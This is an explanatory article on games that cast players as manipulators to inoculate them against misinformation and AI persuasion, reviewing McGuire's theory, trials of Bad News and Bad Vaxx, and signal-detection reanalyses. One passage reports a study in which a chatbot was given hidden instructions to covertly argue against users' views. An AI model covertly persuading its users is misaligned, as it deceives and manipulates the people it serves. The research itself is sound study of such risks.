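# Games in which players manipulate people with AI, as protection against AI persuasion

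## AI persuasion and the idea of inoculating people against it

Inoculation games are short, mostly online games that try to make people harder to manipulate. Many cast the player as the manipulator. In *Bad News*, the player spreads misinformation on a simulated social media feed. Newer games add a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The designers hope that players who have practised a trick will notice when a person or chatbot tries it on them. But the practice might instead make players better at manipulating, or more comfortable with it, and leave them as easy to persuade as before. It could also have these effects on a player while making them harder to persuade.

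The hope that these games can protect people is based on inoculation theory, which the American psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. Much newer experiments suggest why people might need protection. They show how far a chatbot can move people's opinions, but also how rarely people are exposed to such persuasion.

### McGuire's theory

McGuire was interested in beliefs that nobody questions. He supposed that people tend to avoid arguments against what they think, so a belief that everyone around them shares is never tested. They are very sure of it but have no practice in defending it. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment. The remedy was a small dose of the infection, which another McGuire paper from the same year described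 as an argument against the belief in a weakened form "that stimulates—without overcoming—his defenses".

An inoculation of this kind has two parts, threat and refutational pre-emption. Threat is the person's realisation that a belief is open to attack. It usually comes from a forewarning ("people will try to talk you out of this"), but an unexpected counterargument can also produce it. In refutational pre-emption, the person meets a counterargument together with its rebuttal. Threat motivates people to defend the belief, and the rebuttal gives them material for doing so. More threat does not reliably bring more resistance, and Compton and van der Linden (2026), in *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, suggest treating threat as a threshold that a message has to reach.

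McGuire tested the idea on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using four health beliefs that students took for granted, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. The students thought they were taking a test of analytic ability. They read messages of about 600 words and then rated their own beliefs on a 15-point scale. "Supportive" messages gave reasons for a belief, "refutational" messages raised two objections to it and rebutted them, and attacks argued that it was wrong.

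Belief averaged 12.44 with no messages and 9.94 after the attack alone. When students first read a refutation of the objections used in the attack, belief averaged 12.16 afterward, almost as high as with no messages. When they first read only supportive reasons, it averaged 10.54.

The same data show two problems for anyone who wants to turn the theory into a game. First, when the attack used objections other than those the students had seen refuted, refutation alone gave no protection, and belief fell to 9.96. Adding supportive arguments to the refutation raised that figure to about 11.25, and McGuire's other experiments found some protection against new arguments, though less than against familiar ones. Transfer, the spread of protection beyond the material a person has practised on, was therefore in doubt from the beginning. Second, the supportive message raised belief more than any other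 defence before any attack, to 13.48, but protected poorly, so people's confidence after the treatment was a poor guide to how well they would resist.

Unlike many classic results in psychology, the first inoculation experiment has largely held up when repeated. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, reran McGuire and Papageorgis's experiment on 679 students at Dutch universities, leaving two to seven days between the defence and the attack. Belief then fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, by 2.22 among students with no defence and by 2.40 among those who had read only supportive arguments. Inoculation prevented a little over a third of the loss of belief seen in students with no defence. On the value of antibiotics, one of the two beliefs tested, inoculated students did not do detectably better than those with no defence.

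### From defending a belief to spotting a trick

Today's games differ from McGuire's experiments in what they teach and in what they ask people to do.

Each of his messages defended one belief, an approach researchers now call issue-based inoculation. It is limited because nobody can write a rebuttal in advance for every false claim. Technique-based inoculation, the type used in *Bad News*, teaches general methods of misleading people, such as scapegoating or emotional manipulation, which can be used to promote many different claims. Both types are forms of prebunking, which means preparing people before they encounter misleading content.

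Fransen and colleagues doubt that the two types work in the same way. McGuire's treatment was meant to strengthen people's existing beliefs by getting them to think of supporting arguments. Training in techniques helps people recognise manipulation, but a person may recognise a message as misleading and still be influenced by it. Most studies of the games cannot answer this serious objection, because they ask players to judge posts and never try to change their minds.

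The other change is from passive inoculation, in which people read or watch a ready-made refutation, to active inoculation, in which they produce the material themselves. McGuire and Papageorgis tried both. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, recounts that about half of their students who wrote without an outline came up with one defensive argument or none. Fransen and colleagues read the original averages as showing that writers and readers ended up about equally resistant. Inoculation researchers have since dropped these writing tasks.

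Games revived the active form of inoculation, but players in the manipulator role write attacks, whereas McGuire's students wrote defences. In the original theory, much of the protection came from refutation. A game that has people compose misleading posts has to supply that refutation some other way, through its commentary or through the player's own awareness that the posts are bogus. Whether writing arguments protects people better than reading them is also less settled than the enthusiasm for games might suggest. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, counts games among the interventions that reduce people's susceptibility to misinformation, but notes that few studies have compared active and passive inoculation directly.

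### How persuasive AI is now

AI persuasion here means a change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices caused by AI-generated content or conversation. It need not involve lying or trickery. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far, which compared leading language models with people who had good reason to think themselves persuasive. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted ratings, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI shifted them.

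| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, had been paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Humans matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length.

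The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. A separate experiment let participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and compared the AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for years. Talking to the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus, and talking to the AI raised them by 21.3 percent.

Most of the change in attitudes wore off. Among participants the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, but the humans' effect no longer was.

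All these people had signed up for a paid study and talked about a topic somebody else had picked, whereas users outside a survey choose their own topics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied how much that matters. They built a working chatbot service, recruited registered voters from three American states and let them use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A control group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group did too, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

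Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Dividing a change by it lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires. In this experiment one standard deviation was roughly 1.4 points on a five-point scale, so the covert campaign shifted the average answer by 0.05 of a point and the open conversation by 0.49. If opinions follow a bell curve, the conversation's shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile, while the covert campaign's shift of 0.034 would move them to the 51st. Velez and colleagues also estimated the effects on a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The conversation would produce a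 change of 21 percentage points and the covert campaign a change of 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economic topics. But the estimated effect on people whom the covert arguments did reach was still only 0.068, perhaps because a remark in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained argument.

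The two sets of results are broadly compatible, since a chatbot is very persuasive once someone is arguing with it, but everyday use seldom leads to an argument. Training people to resist is therefore most useful where a persuasive conversation does take place, as when a voter replies to a campaign's AI-run text messages. It is less useful against a hidden slant in a general assistant, which had only a tiny effect in this evidence. However, Velez and colleagues tested only one issue and gave their chatbot deliberately restrained instructions.

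Inoculation may not suit this kind of persuasion. In their policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade by providing information, and a player who has learned to spot impersonation or inflammatory language may find little of either in a stream of factual claims. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes inoculating students against distortion by AI assistants, but describes the proposal as untested. It also points out that McGuire protected an existing belief against a hostile message, whereas the user of an assistant has to learn when to trust a system that is often useful and tends to agree with them.

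### Three places for AI in a game

A language model can help the player write. The player picks a target and a technique, and the model drafts the post. The model can also simulate the audience, such as voters or forum users, who react as the player tries to win them over with written messages. Or it can be the opponent, which argues with the player or tries to steer the player's decisions. A single game can combine these roles, but each gives practice at something different.

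A player with an AI ghostwriter chooses and edits messages more than they compose them, and McGuire's work does not show that choosing a manipulative message has the same effect as inventing one. An AI audience can react instantly to every attempt, but the player may learn what sways a language model rather than what sways people. Playing against an AI opponent is closest to the original sequence of a weak attack followed by a strong one, because the player is the one under attack. The game still has to keep the attack weak and supply the refutation, since a capable model without those limits would persuade the player rather than inoculate them.

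### What a game might change

Claims that a game "works" can refer to at least four outcomes, and success at one of them says little about the others.

The simplest skill is recognising a technique, which means naming the trick used in a post. Judging content is harder, because the player has to tell misleading posts from sound ones. Researchers call this ability discernment, and they have to separate it from response bias, a general tendency to call posts misleading (or sound) whatever they are. For example, someone might flag 50 of 100 misleading posts and 20 of 100 sound ones before a game, then 70 and 40 afterwards. They catch more of the misleading posts, but only because they have become more suspicious of all posts.

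Resisting a live persuader is the outcome that matters most for AI. Researchers can measure it by how far a conversation shifts someone's attitude, or by compliance, the share of decisions in which a person takes the option that a manipulative AI promotes. There are good reasons not to infer resistance from people's ability to recognise or judge what a persuader is doing. Participants in Velez and colleagues' overt conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" than people who had chatted about autumn did, but their views still moved. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

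Playing may also affect how skilled players are at persuading others and how willing they are to do it. Hackenburg and colleagues have suggestive evidence on skill. They gave 43 of their debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. But these debaters were already highly skilled, and beginners may have more to learn.

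Playing the manipulator could also change what the player believes. Foster had a class of psychology undergraduates spend five minutes writing arguments against statements that most of them accepted, including McGuire's health beliefs. Those whose opinions changed generally moved towards what they had written, and more students had changed their opinions a week later. The study was a small pilot with no comparison group, so it is weak evidence. But it resembles a game that leaves out the refutation, because the students wrote attacks and never read a rebuttal.

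## How a game puts the player in the manipulator's role

Foster's students had to think up their own arguments. In *Bad News*, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player instead sees a short text or picture at each step and picks from a few responses. DROG, a Dutch organisation that works against disinformation, wrote the game with researchers at the University of Cambridge, including Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden. The first version, in Dutch, came out in November 2017.

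The player has two scores, followers and credibility. According to DROG's *Information Sheet* (2018), a guide for teachers, both rise when the player picks what a real producer of disinformation would pick. The player loses followers or credibility by lying too blatantly, choosing something ridiculous or acting too much like a good journalist. The aim is to collect as many followers as possible without losing too much credibility. The scoring therefore teaches players that disinformation has to stay believable to work.

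### A session of *Bad News*

The story has six levels, and in each the player earns a badge for one manipulation technique. The player starts with no followers and an angry post on a simulated Twitter, such as one about a failing government or the Flat Earth Society.

For the impersonation badge, the player poses as an official account and chooses one of three hoaxes: Donald Trump declaring war on North Korea, an American earthquake agency reporting a magnitude 9.3 quake near London, or the television channel Nickelodeon cancelling *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Two simulated users fall for the hoax. According to the technology site Digital Trends, the player then learns that most readers missed the misspelling in "Donald J Turnp". Next, the player founds a news site and chooses its name and slogan. DROG wants players to see how easy this is, and that looking professional doesn't prove a site is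 legitimate.

The player now needs stories for the new site, and the emotion badge is for stories that make people feel something. The player picks climate change or genetically modified crops, and an on-screen guide pushes for an extreme claim, either that climate change is a hoax or that the crops will bring about the apocalypse. The player can then attack the scientists, tell an emotional story or discuss the science. Discussing the science is poorly received. If a meme or article gets angry replies from followers, the game counts it as a success.

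In the third badge, Polarisation, the player learns that a manipulator need not invent anything. A player who chooses to publish something real gets praise and then this advice, quoted by The Daily Dot: "It's often better to blow an existing story way out of proportion." The real event is a chemical spill, a small-town bribery scandal or a heavy-handed arrest. The player decides whom to blame, finds that hardly anyone cares, and is offered bots, automated accounts that make a story look popular. Accepting adds 4,000 followers at once. Two interns at the news site Coda Story, who wrote up their session, had 539 when they reached this point. Repeated refusals end the game.

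In the conspiracy level, the designers make the player fail first. The first theories on offer are all absurd, such as the idea that schools dropped cursive handwriting to stop people reading the *Communist Manifesto*, and followers object. The player recovers with a more plausible theory about vaccines or Agenda 21, a non-binding United Nations plan for sustainable development. The player earns points for casting doubt on the official account and asking leading questions, and loses points for wild claims.

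A fact-checker then debunks the theory, which sets up the badge for discrediting. The player can apologise, do nothing or take revenge. Apologising loses the player points, but all three options lead to the same choice between denying the accusation and attacking the fact-checker. Either works, and followers support the player, who has now seen how attacking a critic can replace answering the criticism.

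Trolling, here meaning baiting people into an emotional reaction, combines the earlier techniques. After a plane crash, the player suggests a cover-up, impersonates a victim's relative or doctors a photograph, and can use the bots to spread a hashtag. The chairman of the fictional body investigating the crash eventually resigns. The guide congratulated the Coda Story interns on making a scandal "with nothing but a few well-placed clicks", and they finished with more than 12,000 followers.

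Much of this is advice to a propagandist. "Never apologise" teaches manipulation, and the player has to work out from it how to resist. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* (van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton, 2020) describes the game's inoculation as combining warnings about fake news with weakened doses of the techniques. The paper adds that simulated users' replies show players the harm they are doing. These replies are a much less direct refutation than the rebuttals McGuire's students read, and how much players learn from them probably depends on how they interpret the game's humour.

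### Other scripted games

*Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* (Henderson and Pallett, 2026) reviews 22 games. Nine put the player in the manipulator's role, and eight cast the player as someone who fights misinformation. In *Cat Park*, the player changes sides partway through. The rest are mostly quizzes. Ten of the other games share the design of *Bad News*, a linear story told mainly in text. Henderson and Pallett suspect that designers copied this successful game because nobody knew which parts of it mattered.

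The games differ mainly in subject and length. In *Harmony Square* the player runs a disinformation campaign that divides a peaceful community. *Go Viral!* takes five minutes, covers three techniques used in misinformation about COVID-19 (fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories), and ends with a score that players can compare with other people's. *Radicalise* covers extremist recruiters' methods and has a separate edition for Iraq. *Bad Vaxx*, about vaccines, has four characters, each with a favourite technique: Ann McDotal tells emotional stories, Dr. Forge fakes expertise, Ali Natural argues that natural things are good for you, and Mystic Mac sees conspiracies. The player can join them as an apprentice or try to defeat them.

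*Fake News*, one of the earliest of these games, uses printed cards. A group receives a character with a motive, such as Paula for Political Posturing, who wants political gain and relies on exaggeration, personal attacks and an appeal to the common man. The group then assembles an article on immigration from the cards in that character's style. The cards do not show which character they belong to, so the players have to work out which passages fit.

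That, like much of *Bad News*, is closer to recognising manipulation than to producing it. Choosing the most effective of three ready-made posts takes some thought about the audience, but the player does not have to write the post, and a poor choice often leads back to the same story. The designers of *Breaking the News* (2025) stress that it lets players create content as well as choose it, and some newer games use language models to respond to what players write. The scripted games are active inoculation only in a weak sense, so their trials provide little evidence about how inventing a manipulative message affects people.

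### Does playing beat reading?

Many trials of these games cannot show whether playing the manipulator works better than passive teaching, because the comparison group played *Tetris*. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) found that *Bad News* lowered trust in fake posts by 0.60 standard deviations relative to *Tetris*, but acknowledged that they had not compared the game with a passive treatment. *Tetris* teaches nothing about misinformation, so a leaflet might have beaten it as well. In later replications by Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), reported in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, trust fell in true posts as well as fake ones.

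A trial in China compared a game with something like a leaflet. In *Game-based inoculation versus graphic-based inoculation to combat misinformation*, Hu, Ju and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 180 people, mostly university students, to three groups of 60. One group played a five-minute game in which they spread misinformation to gain followers. Another saw graphics about the eight techniques used in the game, and the third played *Tetris*. Everyone rated the accuracy of five false and five true posts on a five-point scale before the treatment, straight after it and two weeks later.

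Compared with the *Tetris* group, players rated false posts 0.59 of a point lower immediately afterwards, and people who had seen the graphics rated them 0.30 lower. Only the game's difference from *Tetris* was statistically clear at that stage. The 0.30 gap between the game and the graphics was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one that large about a quarter of the time. The plausible range ran from a large advantage for the game to a slight one for the graphics. Hu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the game was more effective at reducing belief in misinformation. Two weeks later, both groups rated false posts reliably lower than the *Tetris* group did, by 0.61 of a point for the game and 0.40 for the graphics. Neither treatment changed how people rated true posts.

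*Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of *Go Viral!* in which the game and a set of infographics also had effects of comparable size at first. A week later, only the game's effect was still significant, whereas the Chinese graphics remained effective for two weeks. According to Henderson and Pallett, some findings in older inoculation research favour active methods and others favour passive ones.

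My reading of these results, if one had to bet, would be a small advantage for games.

Even if a game clearly outperformed a graphic, that would not show that producing content was the reason, because the game also adds a story, scores, humour and instant feedback.

### Manipulators against defenders

The *Bad Vaxx* trial is a better test of the role itself, because Appel and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two sides of the same game. They ran three studies with a total of 2,326 American adults, and the last and largest used a nationally representative sample. Participants played *Tetris*, the "good" version in which they fought the four characters, or the "evil" version in which they helped them.

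Immediately afterwards, all participants saw 12 posts about vaccines, on average six manipulative and six neutral. The researchers had written the posts in matched pairs. For example, the manipulative post "Vaccine database wiped by government to hide uptick in admitted vaccine injuries" was paired with the neutral "The US database on vaccine injuries launched." Participants rated on a seven-point scale how manipulative each post was, how confident they were in that judgement and whether they would share the post.

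The table gives the advantage of each version over *Tetris* in standard deviations, pooled across the three studies.

| Outcome | "Good" version | "Evil" version |
|---|---|---|
| Rating manipulative posts as manipulative | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Discernment between manipulative and neutral posts | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Confidence in judging manipulative posts | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Preference for sharing neutral over manipulative posts | 0.34 | 0.11 |

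Players of both versions did better than *Tetris* players on every listed measure. Defenders and manipulators were about equally good at spotting manipulative posts, and the defenders' lead came largely from rating neutral posts as less manipulative. In the third study, defenders gave neutral posts an average manipulativeness rating of 3.07 and manipulators gave them 3.30, a small but statistically significant difference. Playing the manipulator may make people a little more suspicious of everything, though neither group differed reliably from the *Tetris* players on neutral posts.

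The defenders did better on discernment in all three studies, but the difference was never statistically significant. Their lead on sharing was significant in two of the three.

The evil version may also be a worse game, since Appel and colleagues made it by mirroring the good one, though players enjoyed the two about equally. Defenders had also practised something closer to the test, in which players had to spot misleading posts. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the manipulator role does harm, but fairly good evidence that a game can work without it. It doesn't show whether *Bad News*, which its designers built around a villain from the start, would work as well with a hero.

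### Why the role might protect people

The designers' simplest argument is that people understand a trick better when they have used it themselves. In Behavioral Scientist's *A New Way to Inoculate People Against Misinformation*, the Cambridge team recommends walking "a mile in the shoes of someone trying to dupe you". If so, players who act as manipulators should be better at naming techniques than players who act as defenders. Appel and colleagues tested this in their third study by asking participants which technique, if any, each of 16 headlines used. Manipulators and defenders both got 53 percent right, against 47 percent for *Tetris* players, so the game had taught the techniques, but playing the manipulator had no measurable benefit over playing the defender.

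Memory is another possible explanation. People may remember an idea better if they helped produce it, and van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the game's warnings and practice both help players remember the lesson. The *Go Viral!* trial fits this explanation, since the game's effect lasted longer than that of the infographics, but the Chinese trial does not fit it well. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) used *Bad News* to examine whether memory or motivation sustains the effect. This differs from asking whether producing an idea helps people remember it, because people can remember a game well without having produced anything in it. A direct test would pair each player with someone who watched a recording of the same session, which neither Hu's team nor Appel's did.

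Playing the manipulator may also protect people through threat, the feeling of being vulnerable. Players who fool a simulated crowd with a misspelt name might realise that they would have missed it too. Appel and colleagues thought the evil role might also make people uneasy about what they were doing, and so more eager to defend themselves. The evidence is thin. Henderson and Pallett found that publications on only four of the games had measured threat, using scales based on different definitions of it. Early results for *Go Viral!* suggest that players felt motivated to defend themselves rather than afraid. *Bad Vaxx* is not among the four. Its designers meant both versions to create threat, as Gavi's *Can a game stop vaccine misinformation?* explains, so the trial cannot show what threat contributed.

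Players are also more confident in their judgements after playing *Bad News* and *Bad Vaxx*, which seems to conflict with the idea that they feel vulnerable. They may feel vulnerable first and capable later, but researchers cannot detect that sequence from a single confidence rating taken after the game.

The last explanation is that someone who has just exaggerated a story to win followers may start asking what other people gain from theirs. Some games make the motive explicit. In the Chinese game, the player talks to a sponsor and posts whatever benefits it. But the graphics in that trial also covered hidden sponsors, and Hu and colleagues did not measure whether either group thought more about motives. The overt conversations in Velez and colleagues' experiment also suggest that noticing a motive may not be enough to resist persuasion.

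### Watching people play

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ratings people gave after a game, with no record of what they did during it. For a doctoral thesis, *The Misinformation Game*, Henderson (2025) observed groups playing the *Fake News* card game and interviewed some of the players. The 118 participants also rated fake articles before and after the game. Their ratings did not improve significantly, unlike those in the original study of the game.

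The observations and interviews were more encouraging. Players learned from each other as they handled the cards and worked out together what their character would write. People usually play *Bad News* alone, so it lacks this kind of learning, and a questionnaire about fake articles could easily miss it. The players may also have had an engaging conversation but learned little that would protect them. Groups that talked more did improve slightly more, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

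Some of Henderson's observations suggest a design problem. Groups playing Dennis in Denial scored far higher than groups with other characters, so some characters were evidently harder to match. Yet groups with a hard character did not discuss the cards more than other groups did. Henderson attributes this to the groups learning their score only at the end, so they could not tell they were doing badly. A *Bad News* player, by contrast, sees followers leave after a poor choice. Larger groups did not talk more either, perhaps because some members left the work to others or felt uncomfortable discussing immigration with strangers.

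Participants' politics mattered more than anything about the session. They agreed with fake articles that matched their own leanings 1.37 standard deviations more than with those that didn't. The game also seemed to lower trust mainly in articles from the other side, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Basol and colleagues had a similar worry about *Bad News*, in which players improved least on polarisation. Players can choose whom to attack in that level, so they may never have to practise on a story they would like to believe.

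## Whether players judge content better afterwards

In most trials of *Bad News*, people rate how reliable some social media posts look, usually from 1 to 7, then play the game and rate posts again. In nearly every trial, players rate misleading posts as less reliable the second time. Researchers disagree about whether players have become better at telling misleading posts from sound ones or more suspicious of everything.

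### The designers' trials

Roozenbeek and van der Linden ran the first large study, published in 2019, by adding a voluntary survey to their game. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reports that more than 14,000 players rated the same five posts before and after playing. The researchers wrote three false posts, each built around a technique from the game, and took two true ones from world news. Ratings of the false posts fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, and ratings of the true posts fell by no more than 0.04. But everyone in the study played the game, so it did not measure how far ratings would fall if people saw the same posts twice without playing.

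Basol and colleagues, who included both designers, added a comparison group. They recruited about 200 people online and randomly assigned them to play *Bad News* or *Tetris*. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of 18 invented false posts fell by 0.45 of a point in the *Bad News* group and by 0.09 in the *Tetris* group. They report this difference of about a third of a point as 0.60 standard deviations.

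Only players who came to trust false posts less gained confidence in their judgements. The analysis covered only false posts, though, so someone who had come to distrust everything would also have counted as improving. Participants also rated three true posts, but Basol and colleagues did not report those ratings.

Invented posts may be easier to see through than real ones. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) therefore used misleading posts that had circulated online. Among 1,216 players, the average rating of seven such posts fell from 2.58 before the game to 2.22 after it, or 0.37 standard deviations. Ratings of two real news posts fell from 5.35 to 5.18, or 0.10 standard deviations. Again, there was no control group, because all participants played the game.

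Their second experiment tested whether the game's effect transferred to false headlines that used none of its techniques. The 968 players rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, with the order of the sets reversed for about half of them. Ratings of false headlines fell by 0.11 of a point overall, but the fall was statistically significant in only one of the two orders. Ratings of real headlines fell by 0.27 in one order and rose by 0.32 in the other, so the choice of headlines evidently affected ratings more than the game did.

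People might also be less critical of a claim when it comes from their own political side. In *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups*, Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) showed 657 players misleading headlines on non-political subjects, attributed to left-leaning outlets such as *The New York Times*, right-leaning ones such as Fox News, or no source. Before the game, players rated misleading headlines 3.36 on average when the outlet was on their side and 3.02 when it was on the other. After the game, ratings were 0.55 standard deviations lower for misleading headlines and 0.11 lower for factual ones. The fall for misleading headlines did not depend reliably on the source.

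Traberg and colleagues also found less bias towards one's own side after the game. The gap between the two kinds of outlet shrank from 0.34 of a point to 0.22. They say the game removed the bias, but the remaining gap, though no longer statistically significant, was not close to zero. This study, too, had no group that did not play.

Posts that set groups against each other have been the hardest case for *Bad News*. Harrop, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Inoculation Can Reduce the Perceived Reliability of Polarizing Social Media Content*, made a three-to-five-minute version with only the polarisation level. In a randomised trial with 193 Americans, it was not significantly better than *Tetris*. They then randomly assigned 772 Americans to the short version, the full game or *Tetris*. Reliability ratings of polarising posts fell by 0.22 standard deviations more with the short version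 than with *Tetris*, and by 0.26 more with the full game.

The short version also lowered trust by 0.32 standard deviations in posts that used techniques it had not covered, without reliably lowering trust in real news. This is some of the better evidence for transfer, though the test included only two real news posts. The full game lowered trust in those two posts by 0.24 standard deviations, almost as much as in the polarising posts. Neither version changed how willing people were to share misleading posts.

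The larger trial also supports the worry that players practise only on targets they already dislike. Left-wing players tended to report attacking corporations or the police, while right-wing players tended to report attacking the government or rising crime. But in an earlier study by the same team, which recorded players' actual choices, politics made no difference to what they chose.

### Suspicion and discernment

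Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, offers a way to tell discernment from suspicion. It requires two numbers. *H* is the share of manipulative posts that a person calls manipulative, and *F* is the share of sound posts that the person wrongly calls manipulative. From these come a measure of discernment, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and a measure of response bias, *c*:

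d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of .50 gives 0, .70 gives 0.52, and .30 gives −0.52.

The formulas assume that each post leaves the reader with an impression of how manipulative it is. Impressions of sound posts follow one bell curve, and impressions of manipulative posts follow another with the same width and a higher average. The two curves overlap. The reader calls a post manipulative when the impression passes some cut-off. The distance between the two averages is d′, so it depends only on how different the two kinds of post look to the reader. The position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages is *c*. A negative *c* means that the reader needs little evidence before calling a post manipulative.

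Suppose a player begins with H = .70 and F = .30. The table shows that score and two possible results after a game.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | .70 | .30 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Afterwards, if only more suspicious | .80 | .42 | 1.04 | −0.32 |
| Afterwards, if more discerning | .80 | .30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

In both cases the player now catches 80 percent of manipulative posts, so a trial that tested only manipulative posts would show the same success for both. But the merely suspicious player also doubts many more sound posts than before, and d′ has not improved. The discerning player's *c* also moves a little, because this player calls more posts manipulative than before, but all the additional posts are manipulative.

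The harm from suspicion depends on how much of what people read is manipulative. If 50 of every 1,000 posts in a feed are manipulative, the suspicious player spots 40 of them instead of 35, but wrongly doubts 399 sound posts instead of 285. The discerning player also spots 40, but still wrongly doubts 285 sound posts.

The most common measure of discernment in this field, the average rating of true posts minus that of false ones, does not solve the problem. In a conference abstract on interventions against misinformation, Altay and Pfänder point out that such differences mix sensitivity with response bias. Someone who flags 90 percent of manipulative posts and 59 percent of sound ones has the same d′, about 1.05, as the player who flagged 70 and 30 percent. But the gap between the two shares has shrunk from 40 points to 31. A researcher who looked only at the gap would conclude that this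 person had become worse at judging posts. A shift in suspicion can also widen the gap, depending on how suspicious the person was at first.

### The reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, psychologists at the University of Southampton who had no part in designing the games, applied this theory to data from five published papers, four on *Bad News* and one on *Go Viral!*. Participants had rated posts on a scale rather than classifying each as manipulative or sound, so there was no single cut-off from which to calculate *H* and *F*. The researchers therefore treated each point on the scale as a cut-off, plotted the resulting pairs of *H* and *F* as a curve, and measured the area under it.

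That area is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true post higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Unlike d′, the area does not assume two equal bell curves. The researchers measured response bias separately, with an index that runs from −1 for someone very ready to call posts true to +1 for someone very ready to call them false.

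The table shows how much each group changed between the two rounds of ratings, in standard deviations. In the right-hand column, a positive number means more suspicion. The figures for real-world posts come from a later compilation in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025).

| Group | People | Change in discernment | Change in suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
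| *Bad News* players, 2019 survey | 13,564 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| *Bad News* players, Basol and colleagues | 96 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| *Tetris* players, Basol and colleagues | 102 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| *Bad News* players, real-world posts | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| *Go Viral!* players, online survey | 1,771 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Suspicion rose clearly in every group that played a misinformation game. Discernment improved by a statistically clear amount only in the two largest groups, and the improvement was small. The row for real-world posts shows how much the choice of measure matters. Roozenbeek and colleagues subtracted average ratings and reported that discernment improved by 0.10 standard deviations. The same players improved by 0.02 when measured by the area under the curve.

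Even the gain in the 2019 survey is doubtful. Its true posts described widely covered events, and players rated them close to the top of the scale from the start. The researchers made up the false posts, and nobody could be sure about them. A player who became warier of uncertain claims would lower their ratings of the false posts but not of the familiar true ones, which would look like better discernment in the results.

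In one *Go Viral!* experiment, players did clearly improve, with the area rising from 0.86 to 0.89. But it also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 in the comparison group, which had not played the game. Most of the players' gain may therefore have come from rating the posts again, or from the particular posts used, rather than from the game.

Graham and colleagues, four teams of undergraduates in Canada, reached a similar conclusion with new data. Each team repeated Basol's experiment, with 353 participants in total. The original had very few true posts, so they used eight, along with 24 false ones. Among *Bad News* players, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts by 0.51. The area under the curve did not change, and the data favoured no effect on discernment over an effect by about eight to one.

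### How much suspicion matters

Roozenbeek and colleagues are not alarmed by a small loss of trust in real news, because their players still rated the reliability of real posts above 5 out of 7 after the game. Reputable outlets also make mistakes, so readers may be better off checking a second source before fully believing a headline.

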